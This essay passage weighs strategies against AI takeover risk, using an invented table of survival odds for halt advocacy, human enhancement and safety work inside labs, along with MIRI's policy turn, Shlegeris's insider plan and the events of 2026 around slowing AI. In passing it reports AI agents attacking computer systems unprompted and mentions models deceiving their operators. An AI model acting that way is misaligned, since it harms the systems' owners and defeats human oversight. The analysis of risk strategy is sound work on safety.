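| Plan | Survival in a slow world | Survival in a fast world | Overall chance | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
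| Nothing more | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Halt advocacy | 15% | 1.5% | 2.85% | 0.60 |
| Enhancement | 20% | 1% | 2.9% | 0.12 |
| Inside-lab work | 8% | 2.5% | 3.05% | 1.17 |

Enhancement helps only if progress is slow, because it takes a long time. Work inside the labs helps most if progress is fast, when governments have little time to act and company staff may be the only people who can do anything. The figure for lab work in the slow world is below 10% because the example assumes that such work makes a halt less likely, perhaps by convincing governments that the companies have the problem under control. Many people would dispute that assumption.

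Someone who maximises the overall chance of survival should choose inside-lab work, then enhancement, then halt advocacy. But the three options are so close that if the chance of slow progress were 12% instead of 10%, enhancement would come first, with a 3.28% chance of survival against 3.16% for inside-lab work. Nobody can forecast AI progress precisely enough to tell 10% from 12%.

Inside-lab work also ranks first if the group averages the gain in log-odds over the two worlds, but halt advocacy then ranks well ahead of enhancement. Enhancement gains 1.17 bits in the slow world and nothing in the fast one, which has nine tenths of the weight. Halt advocacy gains about 0.6 bits in either world. In the fast world that is an increase of only half a percentage point, but in log-odds it is almost as large as the five-point increase in the slow world. If the group averages the probabilities first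 and then converts them to log-odds, the gains are 0.70 bits for inside-lab work, 0.62 for enhancement and 0.60 for halt advocacy, which is the same order as plain probability gives. The halt's lead over enhancement therefore comes from the method of averaging, and it is a poor reason to prefer a halt.

A group that planned only for the slow world would choose enhancement and consider work inside the labs worse than doing nothing. But it would be ignoring the world it expects to live in, where that work more than doubles the chance of survival.

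Some people refuse to lower the chance of survival in any world where there is still hope. They would rule out inside-lab work because it lowers that chance in the slow world from 10% to 8%. Of the two remaining options, enhancement gives a slightly higher overall chance of survival than halt advocacy. Choosing enhancement over inside-lab work lowers the overall chance by 0.15 percentage points, which amounts to about 12 million more expected deaths among people now alive.

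The three routes do equally well on the other tests. All are lawful and need no fraud or violence. Each adds about one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, which is far too large to be Pascalian for the group as a whole.

### Whether inside-lab work weakens a halt

If inside-lab work does no harm to a halt, survival in the slow world stays at 10%. The overall chance with inside-lab work rises to 3.25%, and its average gain rises to 1.21 bits. Inside-lab work already ranked first on both measures, and a group planning only for the slow world would still choose enhancement. But a group that refuses to do damage could now choose inside-lab work, which would be its best available option. That group's choice therefore depends entirely on the disputed assumption about whether inside-lab work harms a halt.

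It matters much less to a group that maximises overall probability, because enhancement would become the better choice only if inside-lab work pushed survival in the slow world below 6.5%.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, especially if it is in the lead. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A safety researcher who makes a leading company's products more reliable may help it stay ahead.

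Insiders can also make a halt more likely. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published *Ten people on the inside*, about a handful of worried staff at a company that mostly ignores them. One of the jobs Shlegeris gives them is to collect concrete evidence of danger to persuade more people to act. A commenter pointed out that an irresponsible company might stop them from publishing the evidence, or from doing the research at all. An insider's effect on the chance of a halt therefore probably depends on the job. Publishing evidence that a model deceives its operators helps the case for a halt, but work that the company uses only to reassure regulators may hurt it.

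### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on research and on building a community of people able to do it. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably now take priority over research.

MIRI gave two reasons. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

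MIRI changed its estimates of how likely two of the routes were to succeed, and moved to the one that now looked more likely. It didn't claim that campaigning for a halt was more dignified than research, or assume that governments would listen.

In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believed nothing less would be enough, and called this "the most viable path". MIRI expected ordinary politics to weaken strong laws into useless compromises. It decided to speak bluntly because it thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's. It said people at other organisations often agreed in private but gave a weaker version in public. The strategy already listed a short book for general readers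 among its projects, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025, along with the draft treaty.

MIRI also made a smaller request, asking governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development quickly if they ever decide to. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for surprises without guessing which one will come, because an off-switch would be useful whether the alarm came from a cyberattack, a laboratory experiment or a change of government.

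Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, compared four possible strategies and preferred "Off Switch and Halt". *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* says they prefer it because it depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Yudkowsky's warning about piling up assumptions reflects the same concern. But the likelihood of each condition matters as well as the number. A plan that needs only a treaty with a 2% chance is less likely to work than one that needs three independent things with a 50% chance each.

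One researcher at MIRI disagreed with the change. He or she thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, aimed more at supporting regulation, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next few years. An outside reader feared that MIRI would fail at politics and put people off technical work in the meantime. Both disagreed with MIRI about the odds of success. A third critic disagreed about the odds of disaster, putting the risk of doom this century below 20%, where several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. This critic also thought AI would probably be very good for people alive today, and cared about what people would lose if governments shut it down.

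### Enhancement as something to start anyway

Yudkowsky's reason in 2022 for starting on enhancement, even though it would probably come too late, was that it seemed "a bit more dignified".

That is his own log-odds rule, but in the example plain probability leads to the same conclusion. Enhancement is useless in the fast world, which is 90% likely, but it helps so much in the slow world that it raises the overall chance of survival by one percentage point. It also does no harm if it fails. On these numbers, people should give it up only if they plan solely for the mainline or think the money and talent would do more good on another route.

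Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt first, so that enhanced humans can solve alignment. A reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement asked why people weren't putting more effort into enhancement, for example by trying to run copies of human brains on computers. The reader argued that if a halt was likely to be short or fragile, it would be wasted unless trained researchers were ready when it began. Another reader replied that a halt had to come first because serious enhancement was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off.

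Neither of them disputed the rule, but they disagreed about how long a halt would last and how long enhancement would take. The invented numbers also show why the two routes depend on each other. Suppose campaigners could raise the chance of a slow world from 10% to 12%. Without enhancement, that would add 0.18 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. With enhancement already under way, it would add 0.38 points, about twice as much. Enhancement researchers and campaigners for a halt therefore have a reason to want each other's work to be done.

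### Planning for a company that doesn't much care

People who favour work inside the labs usually start by assuming that nobody is likely to do much about the risk. *Ten people on the inside* describes a company that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously. Its ten worried employees have little influence. They can only do things the company would find easier to tolerate than to fire them for, so their safety measures must need few resources and hardly slow anyone else down.

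Shlegeris thinks even ten safety-minded people inside a company could reduce the risk substantially, and writes that "[t]en is much better than zero". Safety-minded people outside the company could help by developing techniques that ten people could install on a small budget. So when staff at a company with very few safety people are thinking of leaving, Shlegeris usually advises them to stay, depending on their skills. The advice doesn't extend to Anthropic, which already has many such people.

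Several commenters thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safety measure makes someone else's work harder, except perhaps checking records afterwards to see how staff used AI. *Ten people on the inside* imagines the team getting 3% of the company's computing power. The same commenter guessed 0.3%, because the company would find better uses for the rest, but thought a team could still do useful work with that much. Others feared that the company would keep the team away from important projects, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or hand its most dangerous work to a small and secret group.

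Shlegeris plans for a careless company because that scenario seems quite likely and seems to leave room for improvement. Greenblatt's Plans A to D apply the same reasoning to a wider range of futures. Shlegeris complains that too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a large lead, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about people who plan for a convenient world. One commenter's caution applies to both of them. Some plans are much more useful than others, so the best plan may still be one that works only in a minority of futures, as enhancement does in the example.

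So MIRI and Shlegeris mostly agree about how to choose and disagree about what ten people could achieve. In the example, inside-lab work ranks first because it raises survival in the fast world from 1% to 2.5%. If it raised survival there only to 1.2%, and still weakened a halt, the overall chance of survival would be 1.88%, slightly worse than doing nothing. No decision rule can settle which figure is right. The lower one will seem more believable to someone who thinks a superintelligence will defeat any safety measure a small team can install, and the higher one to someone who expects the first dangerous systems to be weak enough for such measures to hold.

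A reader who accepts Shlegeris's picture might still prefer to change the situation it describes. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, objects that Greenblatt's plans treat political will as fixed when people could work to increase it. The author counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But in US AI governance, researchers outnumber advocates by 3.6 to 1. The author, who has an obvious interest in the matter, would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

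The post also suggests that AI company employees could press their chief executives to speak more frankly to heads of state, or even resign publicly. Resigning conflicts with Shlegeris's advice to stay. A safety researcher who resigns might make a halt more likely, but would lose some influence in the fast world, where no halt is coming. Whether resigning is worthwhile depends on how much the researcher could achieve by leaving or by staying, and on how many colleagues remain.

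### Calls to slow down in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed new proposal for using political will in July 2026. Greenblatt helped write it. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario, in which the United States and China agree to track AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. The planners estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI would then keep improving under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when both countries would stop at AI about as capable as the best human minds and spend roughly ten years using it to solve alignment.

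Plan A includes a halt, but its planners worry about a long one. The agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country might use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, which the planners think would take a little over a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI might eventually need so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it. If the planners are right, a halt is unlikely to last until embryos selected today grow up and become alignment researchers. Plan A would have AI do the alignment research instead. The people at MIRI who want enhanced humans to do it doubt that anyone can trust an AI capable of the hard parts.

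In late July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, saying that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being told to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment work. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and Axios reported that Hassabis also backed the call.

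None of them asked for a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal was to put outside evaluators inside the companies, agree limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seek an agreement with China. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race.

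The White House did roughly what Karpf feared. On 29 September it announced an accord signed by six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and company board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

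In November Amodei went further and proposed a law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that it will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

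Amodei disagrees with MIRI partly about the odds, since he thinks careful companies can make the risk very small and doesn't think a halt is achievable. They also disagree about what to maximise. Someone who counts cured diseases and the danger of dictatorship as well as survival could reject a halt even if it slightly improved humanity's chances of surviving. But if Amodei shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk, he would have to discount most of those benefits, because hardly anyone would be likely to live to enjoy them.

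David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had already attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Terry wrote on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

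These events improve the prospects of a slowdown more than those of a halt. A year earlier, the heads of leading AI companies were not publicly calling for a slowdown, and the United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But the American government has preferred voluntary measures. An adviser to the president has rejected even a law that would let AI development continue, and a treaty to stop development everywhere would go much further.

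### When the odds of a halt change

In 2023, MIRI decided that the situation looked a little less bleak and raised its estimate of what policy work could achieve. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes feeling something like despair for a year or two and now calls the plan "our best hope to do something actually good", but doesn't say how likely governments are to adopt it. No prominent pessimist seems to have published new odds for a halt in response to the events of autumn 2026.

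If one did, the effect would depend on the rule. The table shows which route ranks first in the invented example after each of two kinds of good news. In the first, slow progress becomes 20% likely, perhaps because companies agree to pace themselves. In the second, slow progress stays at 10%, but governments become more willing to sign a treaty, so halt advocacy gives a 25% chance of survival if progress is slow, instead of 15%. The other figures stay the same.

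| Rule | Original numbers | Slow progress is 20% likely | Governments are more willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall chance | Inside-lab work, 3.05% | Enhancement, 4.8% | Halt advocacy, 3.85% |
| Highest average gain in bits | Inside-lab work, 1.17 | Inside-lab work, 1.00 | Inside-lab work, 1.17 |
| Best in the slow world | Enhancement, 20% | Enhancement, 20% | Halt advocacy, 25% |
| Do no damage, then highest overall chance | Enhancement, 2.9% | Enhancement, 4.8% | Halt advocacy, 3.85% |

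People who maximise the overall chance of survival change their minds in both cases, while people who average bits stay with inside-lab work in both and would do so until slow progress was about 42% likely. This is because the fast world has the largest effect on their average, and inside-lab work more than doubles the odds of survival there.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would help alignment researchers much more than it would help anyone trying to raise a more intelligent generation.

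Bad news can change the ranking too. If a halt became impossible, work inside the labs could no longer weaken it, so a group that refuses to do damage could choose that work. The prospects for enhancement would also worsen.

Greenblatt has revised a different estimate, how much a strong agreement would help if the world got one. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt's estimate of the takeover risk under Plan A, the most favourable case, has risen from 7% to about 19%, while the estimate for Plan D is still about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore reduces the risk by about 26 percentage points instead of 38, which makes the benefit about a third smaller. Measured in log-odds, the benefit falls by nearly half, from 3.4 bits to 1.8.

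On the new figures, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely would lower the risk of takeover by 0.26 points. Work inside the labs that cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44.7% would lower the overall risk by 0.3 points if Plan D were certain, and by 0.27 points, about the same as the campaign, if Plan D were 90% likely.
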